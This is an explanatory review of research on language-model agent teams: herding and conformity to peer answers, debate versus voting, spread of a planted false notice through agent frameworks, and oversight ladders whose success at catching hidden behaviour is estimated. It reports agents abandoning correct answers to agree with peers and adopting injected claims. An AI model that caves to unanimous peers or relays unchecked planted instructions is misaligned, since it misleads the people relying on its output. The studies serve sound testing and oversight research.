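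### Forty-eight songs and 168,480 agents

The largest test copies Music Lab, an online experiment with people that Salganik, Dodds and Watts published in 2006. Visitors could sample 48 unfamiliar songs and download the ones they liked. The researchers sorted the visitors into separate "worlds". In most worlds, visitors saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song, but in a control world they saw no counts. All worlds started with the same songs and no downloads, so if a song succeeded in one and failed in another, early visitors' choices probably caused the difference.

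Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, repeated this design with AI agents. They generated 48 new songs, so that no model could have learned in training which were popular, and gave the agents titles and lyrics but no sound. Each agent had an invented persona with its own musical tastes. It looked at all 48 titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each song. For each of 13 models, there were 17 worlds:

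- One isolated world had 1,440 agents, who saw no counts.
- Eight worlds under weak influence had 720 agents each, who saw how many recommendations each song had so far, with the titles in random order.
- Eight worlds under strong influence also had 720 agents each, who saw the counts and found the most recommended songs at the top of the list.

To measure how far influence moved a world away from independent judgement, Hashemi and colleagues compared each song's share of recommendations in that world (p) with its share in the isolated world (q):

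D = Σ p × ln(p/q)

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the shares are identical. If two songs split the recommendations evenly in the isolated world, an 80–20 split gives a divergence of 0.19 and a 90–10 split gives 0.37.

All 13 models changed their recommendations when they saw the counts. Their average divergence was about nine times the human figure under weak influence and four times under strong influence. GPT-5 came close to the human figure under strong influence, while Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, diverged more than eight times as far.

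Worlds with the same model and the same songs also ended up with different hits. Hashemi and colleagues measure a song's unpredictability as the average difference in its share between two such worlds. Unpredictability was close to zero without influence. With influence, it was more than twice the human level for models that do not reason before answering, and modestly above it for reasoning models. For every model under strong influence, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal in the isolated world did.

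Popular opinion in the human worlds drifted back towards independent judgement. In 15 of the 16 human worlds, downloads in the second half of the experiment matched the control world's ranking better than those in the first half. Some AI worlds moved towards the control ranking and others away from it, and under strong influence the average change was near zero. The AI worlds might still have corrected themselves in longer runs.

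Stronger models herded less. Models without reasoning diverged 2.4 times as far as reasoning models under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong influence. Divergence under strong influence also fell as models' scores on a general capability index rose (rank correlation −0.85). But even the models that herded less did not reliably correct themselves.

Choosing between songs has no right answer, so a hit that isolated agents would have ignored is not an error. The agents had to choose four songs by title alone, so the counts may have been the best evidence they had. When Hashemi and colleagues let agents pick 12 titles, divergence and unpredictability fell, so some of the herding probably came from which lyrics the agents read rather than how they judged those lyrics.

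All the agents in each population used the same model, and mixed teams may behave differently. The comparison with humans is also rough, because people heard the songs, chose how many to sample, and downloaded them instead of recommending them.

### Questions with right answers

Two other experiments used questions with known answers. Each model first answered alone, then saw the answers of invented peers and answered again.

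*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 2,500 questions. When three of six peers gave the right answer and the others each gave a different wrong one, models abandoned 15.6% of their right answers. When all six agreed on one wrong answer, models abandoned 62.9%. The effect was smaller when all six gave the right answer, which raised the share of wrong answers that models corrected from 32.7% to 51.5%.

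This comparison exaggerates the asymmetry. Qu and colleagues note that the questions a model first got wrong are probably harder. Also, the right answer already had the most votes in the mixed group, so replacing that group with six right answers is a smaller change than replacing it with six wrong ones.

*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) tested 23 larger open models with groups of four peers, and the results suggest the opposite. The share of wrong answers that models corrected when their peers were right was larger than the share of right answers they abandoned when their peers were wrong. The questions came from MMLU (general knowledge), GPQA (hard science) and SimpleQA (factual recall).

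| Questions | Right answers lost to unanimous wrong peers | Wrong answers corrected by unanimous right peers | Right groups needed per 100 wrong groups to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hussain and Nielbo, MMLU | 25.1% | 59.6% | 42 |
| Hussain and Nielbo, GPQA | 58.9% | 70.0% | 84 |
| Hussain and Nielbo, SimpleQA | 82.2% | 94.3% | 87 |
| Qu and colleagues, seven question sets | 62.9% | 51.5% | 122 |

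The last column counts only groups that contradict the model. On MMLU, for example, the model would lose about 25 right answers to 100 wrong groups and gain about as many from 42 right groups. Whether agents gain from seeing one another's answers therefore depends on how often a unanimous group is right, which the researchers set by inventing the peers.

Giving in can also be reasonable. The models answered only 9.4% of the SimpleQA questions correctly on their own, and an agent with that record has good reason to believe four peers who agree. A model also loses no knowledge when it drops a lucky guess. Hussain and Nielbo therefore looked separately at answers that a model had kept when a single peer disagreed. Four peers still reversed 14.7% of these on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA.

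Peers who claimed to be certain were less persuasive than peers who simply gave an answer, while adding a one-line reason made peers slightly more persuasive. Job titles had a larger effect than reasons. In the experiment by Qu and colleagues, raising the number of peers with labels such as "team leader" from one to five increased the rate of revision towards their answer by about 30 percentage points when the peers were right and 28 when they were wrong. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) also reports that conformity depends on which group the peers are said to belong to.

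Wrong peers can also lead models that made different errors to agree on the same one. Qu and colleagues found that when a model's first answer was wrong and its peers all agreed on a different wrong answer, the model switched to theirs 56.8% of the time. These switches make the shared error harder to outvote.

### Telling agents to stand firm

Hussain and Nielbo measured each model's resistance, the share of right answers it keeps when peers are wrong, and its receptivity, the share of wrong answers it corrects when peers are right. They tried five prompts that might reduce conformity without asking the model to reason at length. The strongest prompt, which asks the model to reflect on its answer, raised resistance on MMLU by 7.9 points but lowered receptivity by 15.3.

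Hussain and Nielbo wrote one of the prompts to avoid this trade-off. It told the model to decide on the merits and change its answer only for a reason it could name. Resistance rose by 4.9 points, but receptivity fell by 10.7. Qu and colleagues saw the same pattern when they asked models to reconsider. The models abandoned right answers less often when their peers unanimously gave a wrong one (41.2%, down from 63.9%), but they also accepted corrections less often when their peers were unanimously right (33.4%, down from 52.7%). A prompt can make an agent less willing to change its answer, but it doesn't give the agent a new way to tell whether the group is right.

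Reasoning step by step can provide one. In the 20 MMLU subjects where a model can work out the answer, such as mathematics, this reasoning raised resistance from 70.7% to 77.9% and receptivity from 62.9% to 72.5%. In the two-rate model, that means a lower error rate and a higher correction rate. Step-by-step reasoning made no clear difference in the 37 subjects that depend on recall. On GPQA, where the models' reasoning was often wrong, it raised resistance and lowered receptivity, as the other prompts had.

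Hussain and Nielbo divided the subjects after seeing the overall pattern, which weakens the evidence. However, a rater who knew nothing of the study classified 56 of the 57 subjects the same way. Hussain and Nielbo expect looking up the answer to help more than reasoning, but they did not test this.

### Majorities that outlast their cause

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied what happens when agents keep reacting to one another. They gave each of 50 agents one of two opinions, such as "cats" or "dogs". At each step, a randomly chosen agent saw the current opinions of all the others and picked one to support. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, a single formula fitted nearly all the choices:

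P(choose A) = ½ × {1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}

Here m is opinion A's lead, from −1 (nobody holds it) to 1 (everybody does), β is the strength of conformity, and h is the model's own leaning towards A. With β = 2 and h = 0.1, an agent picks A 60% of the time when the others are evenly split, but only 12% of the time when 80% of them hold B. If the population starts with a large majority for B, it settles with about 96% holding B, even though each agent leans towards A. At this level of conformity, the wrong majority would collapse only if agents picked A at least about 74% of the time when the others were evenly split.

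De Marzo and colleagues calculated that such lasting majorities were possible for more than 60% of the opinion pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with a Gemini model and 30% with a ChatGPT model. They also tested adding agents that never changed their opinion. On one question, 35 such agents tipped a population of 50 to a new opinion, which it kept after they were removed. In some cases, they calculated that a number under 10% of the population would be enough. An information cascade should be much easier to break than such a majority.

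However, these agents had no evidence to give up, because the questions had no right answers and an agent did not even see its own previous opinion. De Marzo and colleagues also found that more advanced models follow the majority more closely, which seems to contradict the song experiment. The results may differ because De Marzo and colleagues turned reasoning off or kept it to a minimum, while most of the strongest models in the song experiment reasoned and could read the lyrics.

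### Agents with evidence of known strength

AI agents appear to herd much less when they receive private evidence and know how reliable it is. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) used AI agents to repeat a trading experiment first run with 32 finance professionals. Each trader had a private signal about an asset's value and could see the market's history. Depending on the version, the agents followed their own signal in 61–97% of decisions, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. They made cascade trades, which ignore the private signal in favour of the history, in at most 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for the professionals. The agents' cascade trades went against the market trend.

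The AI agents sometimes relied too much on their own signals and lost profit by ignoring the information in earlier trades. They were also sensitive to wording. When Hansen and Lee used red for good news and green for bad, the agents gave very few rational responses. The results are averages across four models, the newest of which is Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) measured how much weight nine models gave to their own evidence and to the choices of one to three advisers. All sources were equally accurate, and the prompt stated their accuracy. Bayes' rule gives every source a weight of 1. The figures in brackets are the accuracies that would justify the estimated weights.

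| Task | Stated accuracy | Weight on own evidence | Weight on an adviser's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 55% | 0.81 (54%) | 1.55 (58%) |
| Medical | 66.7% | 0.57 (60%) | 0.66 (61%) |
| Investment | 70% | 0.85 (67%) | 0.71 (65%) |

The models gave advisers too much weight only in the legal task. The excess was small, since a weight of 1.55 amounts to treating a source that is 55% accurate as if it were 58% accurate. Each level of accuracy came with a different story, so the legal setting itself may also have influenced the result. *Steering the Herd* (2025) similarly reports that language models overreact to private signals that contradict their beliefs, so they need a stronger consensus than perfect reasoners would before they enter a cascade.

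In the quiz experiments, by contrast, models could rely only on their memory or reasoning and knew nothing about their peers' track record. Telling models how reliable each source is may therefore reduce herding, though no experiment has varied this alone. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, mentions another study in which models copied analysts' ratings from their prompts. It adds that nobody has tested which behaviour dominates in live markets.

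### Debate between models

In a debate, several models answer a question, read one another's answers and reasons, revise their own, and then vote. Du and colleagues introduced the method in 2023 and, according to *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), reported gains for GPT-3.5 agents in arithmetic, reasoning and writing biographies. But having several agents vote can improve accuracy even if they never see one another's answers.

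Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the two effects by comparing debates among five agents with a vote on the agents' first answers. This table shows average accuracy on seven sets of questions when every agent saw all the others' answers:

| Model | One agent | Vote without debate | Two rounds of debate | Five rounds of debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
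| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.6% |

With Qwen, debate scored lower than voting after two rounds only because of arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and debate 76%. The two methods were about equal on the other six sets. With Llama, voting was still ahead when arithmetic is excluded.

Choi and colleagues explain the weak effect of debate with a model in which an agent's belief works like an urn of coloured balls. Suppose the urn has six balls for the right answer and four for wrong ones. The agent answers by drawing a ball at random, so it is right 60% of the time. After each round, it adds a matching ball for every answer it receives. If it receives five answers, each with a 60% chance of being right, it adds three right balls and two wrong ones on average, so the expected share of right balls stays at 60%. The actual share rises to 73% if all five answers are right and falls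 to 40% if all five are wrong. The share of right balls is a martingale, which means its expected value stays the same from one round to the next.

The agents' answers nevertheless become more alike, and voting improves accuracy less when answers are similar. If five independent agents are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 68% of the time. If debate brings them all to the same answer without making any one of them more accurate, the majority is right only 60% of the time. In this model, a vote is more accurate before the debate than after it.

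Debate can also make answers worse. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) tested ten teams of three agents, using different combinations of GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. On common-sense questions, all ten teams scored lower after debate than in a vote on their first answers, by 0.8 to 8 points. Seven teams did worse on general knowledge, and four did worse on school mathematics. Many of the differences were small compared with the statistical uncertainty. Telling agents that they would earn a payoff for correct answers did not significantly reduce how many correct answers they abandoned.

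### Where debate has helped

The martingale argument assumes that a right answer is no more persuasive than a wrong one. When Choi and colleagues made agents keep any right answer they reached, Qwen's average after five rounds rose to 82.9%, well above that of the simple vote. A real system cannot do this because the right answers are not known in advance. Choi and colleagues also tested two practical rules that favoured the majority's answer. On average, these did better than ordinary debate but slightly worse than the simple vote.

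Exchanging reasons could make right answers more persuasive. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts the urn model with a theorem by Hu and colleagues. In the theorem, agents use their peers' responses to infer the ideas behind a question, and debate can beat the initial majority vote under certain conditions.

Some experiments find gains over majority voting. *Hear Both Sides* (2026) describes a method that passes on a diverse selection of messages instead of all of them. The method beat a majority vote in 8 of 12 comparisons, by up to 6.5 points, but lost by up to 7.4 points in the others. When Choi and colleagues gave agents roles such as doctor and psychologist for questions on professional medicine, debate scored 84.2% and voting scored 82.4%. Voting remained ahead on mathematics questions with similar roles.

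Using different models is not enough by itself. In most cases that *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) tested, mixed teams of small models did no better than the best team built from copies of one model. Wynn and colleagues found that debate raised the general knowledge score of a team with one agent of each kind from 57.8% to 63.4%. But GPT-4o-mini, the team's strongest member, scored 82.6% alone, so asking only that model would have been better.

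Debate therefore seems most promising when no agent is clearly the best, the messages contain different reasons, and agents can check those reasons. Qwen's arithmetic results show that debate isn't guaranteed to help even when the answer can be checked. Agents may need to work out their own answers again instead of just comparing everyone's. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) also concludes that the evidence for debate depends on the task, the procedure and what researchers compare it with.

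### An experiment that could settle the question

None of these experiments combines strong current models, live peers, checkable answers and private evidence of known strength. A better experiment would use the best models from several companies, with reasoning on. Some rows would mix the models, and others would use only one. Each agent would judge whether a program has a certain bug, using the result of its own unreliable test. The prompt would state how often such tests are right, and the researchers could run the program to find the true answer.

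The agents would answer in turn under three conditions: seeing nothing from the others, seeing only their verdicts, or seeing their verdicts and test results. If each agent's test is right 70% of the time, the majority in a row of 11 agents should be wrong 7.8% of the time if the agents are isolated, about 15.5% if they see only earlier verdicts and reason perfectly, as in the cascade model, and 30% if they all copy the first agent. About 270 rows per condition, or roughly 3,000 decisions, would usually be enough to distinguish the 7.8% rate from the 15.5% rate. This is far fewer decisions than in the song experiment.

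Repeating the test with evidence that is right 55% or 90% of the time would show whether agents follow others too readily only when their own evidence is weak. Some agents should also be able to run the program themselves, with a penalty for doing so, which would test Hussain and Nielbo's prediction about looking things up. Every agent should answer before and after it sees the others' messages, so that researchers can measure its error and correction rates separately.

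## Do errors grow or shrink in working agent teams, and does the layout decide it?

The quiz experiments show what an agent does when it sees other agents' answers. In a working team, agents also rewrite one another's text, divide up tasks and build on earlier results. Two 2026 experiments that tracked errors through such teams seem to contradict each other. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) reports that a measure of unsupported claims fell by more than a third as three agents revised an answer in turn. *From Spark to Fire* reports that a single planted falsehood reached every agent in five of six teams.

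### Three agents revise an answer

Jamshidi and colleagues ran 500 chains, half with two agents and half with three, on ten topics such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. The first agent answered a question. Each later agent received the question and all the earlier answers, and wrote a new answer. The models were GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 70B.

A program split each response into single claims and compared each claim with a list of verified facts. A language model also judged whether each claim was supported. The combined hallucination score runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. In the three-agent chains, it fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last. Factual accuracy, a separate measure of how well the claims agree with the verified facts, fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. In the two-agent chains, the hallucination score fell from 0.413 to 0.345 and accuracy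 from 0.795 to 0.790.

A score of 0.272 does not mean that 27% of the claims were false, because even a fully supported claim scores above zero, and a true claim missing from the list of facts counts against the response. An agent can therefore lower its score by cutting detail.

Jamshidi and colleagues also matched claims between neighbouring versions to see what became of them:

| What happened to the claim | First to second agent | Second to third agent |
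|---|---|---|
| False claim corrected | 31.8% | 38.6% |
| False claim weakened | 18.5% | 20.4% |
| False claim kept | 24.7% | 17.9% |
| False claim made worse | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| Claim deleted | 10.6% | 12.1% |
| True claim distorted or needlessly removed | 3.4% | 4.1% |
| Claim changed in some other way | 2.1% | 1.3% |

The correction rate at each handover was thus roughly a third. These figures are not enough to calculate the error rate per step, because they leave out the true claims that stayed true. The deletions help explain how the hallucination score and factual accuracy could both fall. Removing a doubtful claim improves the hallucination score, but some of the removed claims were true.

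Part of the improvement probably came from a change of model. The published averages match exactly if GPT-5.3 wrote first in every chain and Llama 3 wrote last in every three-agent chain, and Llama 3 may write text that scores better. A separate test of all six possible orders helps distinguish the effect of position from the effect of the model. GPT-5.3 averaged 0.418 when it came first and scored 0.326 and 0.338 in the two orders where it came last. Coming last therefore lowered the same model's score by about 0.09, a little over half of the 0.15 in the main result.

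A single agent with access to documents was more accurate than the three-agent chain, which scored 0.77. The single agent scored 0.80 to 0.82 across the paper's two comparisons, but its hallucination score was worse, at 0.33 to 0.35. Topic mattered more than chain length, since average hallucination scores ranged from 0.265 for photosynthesis to 0.487 for black holes.

The third agent in these chains could compare the second version with the first, and both with the question. But in the financial pipelines of *The Hallucination Snowball*, each agent received only its predecessor's text, as in the children's game of telephone, and most false claims survived to the end.

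Even with the full history, repeated rewriting may gradually introduce errors into a correct text. In the three-agent chains, accuracy fell by about 1.3% of its value at each handover. If it kept falling at that rate, it would drop from 79% to about 61% after 20 handovers. Jamshidi and colleagues report results only for two and three agents, so their experiment doesn't show whether the loss continues or levels off.

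### One false notice reaches everyone

*From Spark to Fire* tested six popular software frameworks for building agent teams, two each for chains, stars and meshes, with three or four agents per team. The first agent's instructions included a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. An agent counted as adopting the notice if its output repeated or relied on it, but not if the agent explicitly rejected it.

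In five of the six frameworks, every agent had adopted the notice by the end of every run. In the sixth, a chain built with LangChain, an average of 89% of agents had. Some teams included a reviewer or quality checker, and those agents adopted the notice too. The layout affected how fast the notice spread. It spread one agent at a time in the chains, reached all the workers at once in the stars after the coordinator repeated it, and reached everyone within three messages in the meshes.

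The agents in the two experiments had different tasks. An agent improving a draft about photosynthesis is looking for mistakes, and it can compare the draft with what it learned in training. An agent told in its instructions that a data source has moved is supposed to act on that information. Neither it nor the agents downstream can check the claim from general knowledge, which doesn't include where a particular project keeps its data.

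The scoring also differs, and two accurate scores can give opposite impressions of the same chain. Suppose a draft contains ten false claims and a chain of agents corrects nine of them. An average over all the claims shows a large improvement, while a test that follows only the tenth claim shows that it reached every agent.

The planted notice survived nearly every time, which is unusual by a rough comparison with the figures from Jamshidi and colleagues. If the two handovers were independent, those figures imply that only about 8% of false claims would survive both at full strength, or about a quarter if weakened claims count too.

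Another result in *From Spark to Fire* suggests that how an error enters matters a great deal. When the researchers inserted a bare false claim as an ordinary message, it reached the final output in at most 12% of runs for most combinations of framework and task, although in one combination it did so in 47%. These figures are not quite comparable with the earlier ones, because they are based on the final output rather than the share of agents, but the difference is large and the frameworks were the same.

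The paper also argues that errors become harder to correct the longer they stay in a team. Its evidence is that an intervention at the second step came after 1.0 rounds of work containing the error, while one at the sixth step came after 3.9. These figures measure how much faulty work had piled up, which would increase with time in any team, not whether the agents resisted a late correction more than an early one.

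### When a claim spreads and when it dies out

*From Spark to Fire* borrows a model from the study of epidemics to describe how a claim spreads. In each round, every agent that holds the claim has a chance β of passing it on to each agent that reads its messages. An agent that already holds the claim drops it with probability δ, which plays the part of a correction rate. A claim that only a few agents hold will tend to spread if:

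βρ(A) > δ

A is the table of who reads whose messages. Its spectral radius, ρ(A), is the factor by which the number of exposures grows per round in the long run. In a mesh of five agents, each message reaches the four others, so ρ(A) is 4. In a star of five, the coordinator's messages reach four workers, but each worker's messages reach only the coordinator, so exposures multiply by four every two rounds and ρ(A) is 2.

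Suppose β is 20% and δ is 50%. In the mesh, βρ(A) is 0.8, which is more than 0.5, so the claim spreads. If each agent has a 1% chance of holding the claim in one round, half of that disappears by the next round, leaving 0.5%. The four other agents add 4 × 20% × 1%, or 0.8%, for a total of 1.3%. The claim becomes 30% more common in each round until few agents are left to convince. In the star, βρ(A) is only 0.4, so the claim becomes about 10% rarer in each round and eventually dies out.

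But the layout alone does not decide whether an error spreads. The claim would die out in the mesh too if agents there were better at correcting themselves, with δ at 90%, and it would spread even in the star if agents were more credulous, with β at 30%. Connecting more agents lowers the level of credulity at which errors start to spread, but whether a team reaches that level depends on what its agents know and can check.

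The condition is a poor guide for one-way chains. In these chains, ρ(A) is zero because a claim can never return to an agent that has passed it on. The formula correctly implies that a claim cannot keep multiplying, but one bad claim reaching the end is enough to spoil the pipeline's result. If each agent passes the claim on 90% of the time, it reaches the last of five agents 66% of the time (0.9⁴). In one of the paper's tests, 92% of the agents in a one-way chain ended up repeating the planted text.

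The researchers tested the model on groups of five agents passing along a meaningless codeword. The model's curves closely matched the observed spread in all the layouts, with δ between 0 and 2.5% per round. A codeword is neither true nor false, so the agents had no reason to drop it. The test shows how readily teams pass text along, but the near-zero δ is not evidence that agents rarely correct mistakes.

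The model also assumes that every agent has the same β and that each exposure is an independent attempt to persuade. In the experiments by Qu, Fu and Hu, unanimous peers were far more persuasive than divided ones, so exposures are probably not independent. An agent that hears the claim from one colleague and a contradiction from another may well look for the source.

### Where the error enters

A mistake by the coordinator of a star can spread much further than the same mistake by a worker. In both star frameworks that *From Spark to Fire* tests, a false claim that started with the coordinator reached 100% of the team. When it started with a worker, the rate was 15.9% in one framework and 9.7% in the other.

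The claim spread six to ten times as far when it started in the centre, even though the layout was the same in both cases. Someone who tested only one case could conclude that a star is safe or that it is dangerous, depending on which case they tested.

A team may do better with its strongest model as a worker than as the coordinator. Kim and colleagues built star-shaped teams for web research from a strong and a weak model from the same company, and tried each model as coordinator. With models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, teams scored 2 to 5 percentage points higher when the strong model filled the worker roles. The differences are small for a test of 100 tasks, but they all favor strong workers. Perhaps the workers did most of the difficult work in these tasks, whereas the planted-claim experiment measured only how far an error spread.

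### The same layout helps on one task and hurts on another

Planted errors show how a team responds to a particular mistake, but not whether it ends up making more mistakes than one agent would. The latest version of the study by Kim and colleagues compares single agents with teams in 260 combinations of model, layout and task. All of them had roughly the same budget of tokens, so a team could not win just by doing more work. The table shows how often one agent succeeded on five of the six sets of tasks, and the relative change with each kind of team:

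| Task | One agent | Star | Mesh | Isolated workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +75% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 0% | +9% | −35% |
| Office work | 62.9% | −1% | +6% | −11% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −3% | −5% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50% | −42% | −70% |

The hybrid layout, a star whose workers can also exchange messages, gained 73% on financial analysis and lost 39% on planning. Across all the tasks and layouts, large gains and losses nearly cancelled out, leaving an average change of −0.3%.

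The task mattered more than which layout was used. In financial analysis, one agent can read company filings while another looks at the news, and a coordinator can combine their findings. The Minecraft tasks are short sequences in which each action depends on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put the blocks in place and crafted the wall. A team split these jobs among separate agents and had one of them check an inventory that everyone could already see.

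This kind of failure can happen without an error spreading. The team had to use part of its fixed budget on messages, which left less for the work. A team with a larger budget might have lost less, but the comparison with one agent would no longer have been fair.

The most robust pattern was that teams helped less when a single agent was already good at the task. Kim and colleagues put the turning point at a success rate of about 45%, but this is only a rule of thumb. On the sixth set, a series of computer administration tasks, a single agent succeeded 34.4% of the time, yet the star did 19% worse. The results for administration and software are less certain than the others because they rest on 20 tasks for each combination.

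### What 17.2 and 4.4 measure

Kim and colleagues also write that isolated workers amplify errors 17.2 times and a star layout 4.4 times. These factors estimate extra computation, not extra wrong answers. A single agent failed more than half of all tasks, so no team could have failed 17 times as often.

The share of failed tasks changed far less. Kim and colleagues put the increase at a factor of about 1.1 to 1.3, but the average success rates in the paper give a figure in that range only for isolated workers:

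| Compared with one agent | Isolated workers | Star | Mesh | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra computation, estimated from logs | 17.2 | 4.4 | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| Failed tasks, from average success rates | 1.18 | 1.01 | 0.98 | 1.03 |

The factor of 17.2 is hard to interpret even as a measure of coordination, because isolated workers never communicate and the paper reports a coordination failure rate of 0% for them. The researchers also used a single factor for each layout across all tasks, although a layout's effects varied enormously between tasks.

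When Kim and colleagues built a statistical model to predict success, the error factor had no detectable effect of its own (p = 0.66), but it had a small effect in combination with the single agent's success rate (p = 0.02). The factor takes only one value per layout, so this test has little power to separate the effect of errors from the effects of the layout's other features.

The last step only joined the isolated workers' texts, so two workers with a correct answer could not outvote a third with a wrong one. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about isolated workers whose answers go to a vote.

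The paper has better evidence that contact between agents can remove mistakes. Compared with a single agent, factual errors were on average 22.7% less common in the three layouts where agents could check one another, and 4.6% more common with isolated workers. Agents omitted earlier information at a rate of 8.3% in the star and 11.2% in the mesh, compared with 24.1% with isolated workers. But the hybrid made more numerical errors than a single agent, because rounding mistakes spread between its agents. Fewer factual errors did not lead to more completed tasks on average, probably because checking used up much of the budget.

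The ranking of layouts may change as models improve. On the web research tasks, Kim and colleagues tried three language models newer than those in the main study. Isolated workers did 22% worse than a single agent with GPT-5.2, but 11% better with Gemini 3.0 Pro and 6% better with Gemini 3.0 Flash. The statistical model had correctly predicted the best layout in 87% of the cases held back from the original data. For each of the newer language models, it predicted that the hybrid would do best, but a star or a mesh did better.

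### Predicting a team's errors from its members

If the effect of a layout depends on the agents in it, one could measure each agent separately and use the results to predict the team's behavior. Yu and colleagues tried this with their six team designs. They ran each team twice on the same question, once with a planted error and once without. A language model then scored how much the error had changed the content of every agent's input and output.

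From 100 such questions, they estimated how strongly each agent responds to a change in what it receives. They then multiplied these responses along each path that messages take and added the results. If the summariser in the thermostat pipeline passes on 80% of a change in its input and the writer passes on 50%, the calculation predicts that 40% of the change will reach the draft. A second route carrying another 10% would raise the prediction to 50%. The actual method tracks four kinds of error at once, so it can account for a factual error in the input that leads to an irrelevant passage in the output.

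Yu and colleagues then used new questions to test whether the method could rank conditions by how strongly the final output would respond. The rank correlation between prediction and measurement was 0.83 to 0.85 for the three Qwen models, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. A simpler method, which predicted the final change from the planted error without using information about the agents in between, reached only 0.36 to 0.58. Knowing how each agent responds and who reads whom therefore helps predict how the team's final output will change.

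The method did much less well at predicting the size of the response. Its average error was 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 or 0.26 for the simpler method. Across ten subject areas, the average error ranged from 0.02 to 0.49. A designer could use the method to choose the less vulnerable of two teams, but not to guarantee that an error will stay below some limit.

The calculation also assumes that effects add up, so it cannot represent an agent that rejects a false figure when a second document contradicts it but accepts the figure when both documents contain the same error. Someone who adds an extra source is hoping for that kind of agent. The scores also measure how far the text changed, not the chance that the final answer is wrong.

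The team's design made a large difference to the accuracy of the final answers. With Qwen2.5-14B, the oldest of the three models, a planted error in the input shared by all the agents cut the mesh's accuracy from 38% to 8%. The accuracy of a team whose agents gave one another feedback over a fixed number of rounds fell only from 34% to 28%. But the two designs also differed in their agents' roles and the order in which the agents acted, so the pattern of messages may not explain the whole gap.

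Measuring each agent can also help find where a problem began. An agent late in a chain may produce bad work only because it received bad work. Yu and colleagues disabled one agent in a team and tried to identify it from the changes in everyone's output. When they judged each agent by its own changes, they identified the disabled agent 43% of the time. When they subtracted the part of each agent's changes that could be attributed to the agents before it, they identified it 77% of the time.

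In another test, they used their estimates to choose one agent in each team and gave it documents relevant to the question. Accuracy rose by an average of 19 percentage points over teams with no documents, while token use rose by 16%. Giving the documents to every agent used many more tokens, and was about as accurate as giving them to one agent with two of the models but clearly more accurate with Qwen2.5-14B. This fits the other experiments, in which teams corrected ordinary mistakes they could recognise but passed on a notice they could not check.

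### What a decisive comparison would hold fixed

None of these experiments changes only the layout. A decisive one would give the same models the same tasks, roles, documents and total budget, and vary only who receives whose messages. It would test isolated workers in two ways, once with a vote and once with their texts joined. Each model would take every position equally often, so that a good result for the last agent could not come from always putting the same model there.

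The errors should also vary in a controlled way. Some would be mistakes the models made in earlier runs, and others would be invented. Each would enter once as an ordinary message and once in an agent's instructions, at the centre of the team and at its edge. In half the runs, the agents could open a source that exposes the error.

After every handover, the researchers would record which false claims had survived and which true claims had been lost. That would give separate estimates of the error rate and the correction rate, and a team could not improve its score just by writing less. Distinguishing a 60% survival rate from a 50% one would take about 390 planted claims per condition, each in a separate run.

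If the layout decides whether errors grow or shrink, chains, stars and meshes should still differ when the agents can open the source. If those differences mostly disappear, access to evidence matters more than the layout.

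## Do further layers of AI oversight correct errors or endorse them?

If one overseer misses errors, an obvious remedy is to add another. Designers can do this in three ways:

- In a panel, several overseers review the same work.
- In a review of verdicts, one overseer judges whether another's verdict is sound, as the second overseer of the thermostat briefing did.
- In a ladder, a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then supervises one that is stronger still. Christiano designed reliability amplification for a scheme of this kind.

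Ladders are meant for a future in which AI models do work that people cannot check directly. Panels and reviews of verdicts are already practical for ordinary work.

### How far a ladder can reach

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, calculated how many rungs a ladder should have. They treat each rung as a contest between an overseer and the model it supervises, and rate both on the Elo scale used in chess. An overseer with rating G succeeds against a model with rating H with probability:

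P(success) = 1 / [1 + 10^((H − G)/400)]

An overseer succeeds half the time when its rating equals that of the AI it oversees, and about 9% of the time when it is rated 400 points lower. A chain of overseers works only if every overseer succeeds, so their probabilities of success multiply.

Smaller steps make each rung easier but add more places to fail. Suppose that overseeing is the easier job, which gives an overseer a 400-point advantage over a model of the same general ability. The model at the top of the ladder is 800 points stronger than the first overseer. The formula then gives:

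| Rungs | Success at each rung | Success of the whole ladder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 10 | 86% | 23% |

Extra rungs lower the success rate when overseeing is no easier than the job overseen. For example, if the top model is 400 points stronger, oversight succeeds 9% of the time with one rung and 6% with two.

Engels and colleagues rated real models in four games, each between an overseer and a model trying to defeat it. They then calculated how often the best ladder would succeed across a 400-point gap in general ability. The success rate was 51.7% for judging a debate, 13.5% for the party game Mafia, 10.0% for spotting hidden behaviour in code and 9.4% for a role-played crisis at an AI company. Debate looks best mainly because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time.

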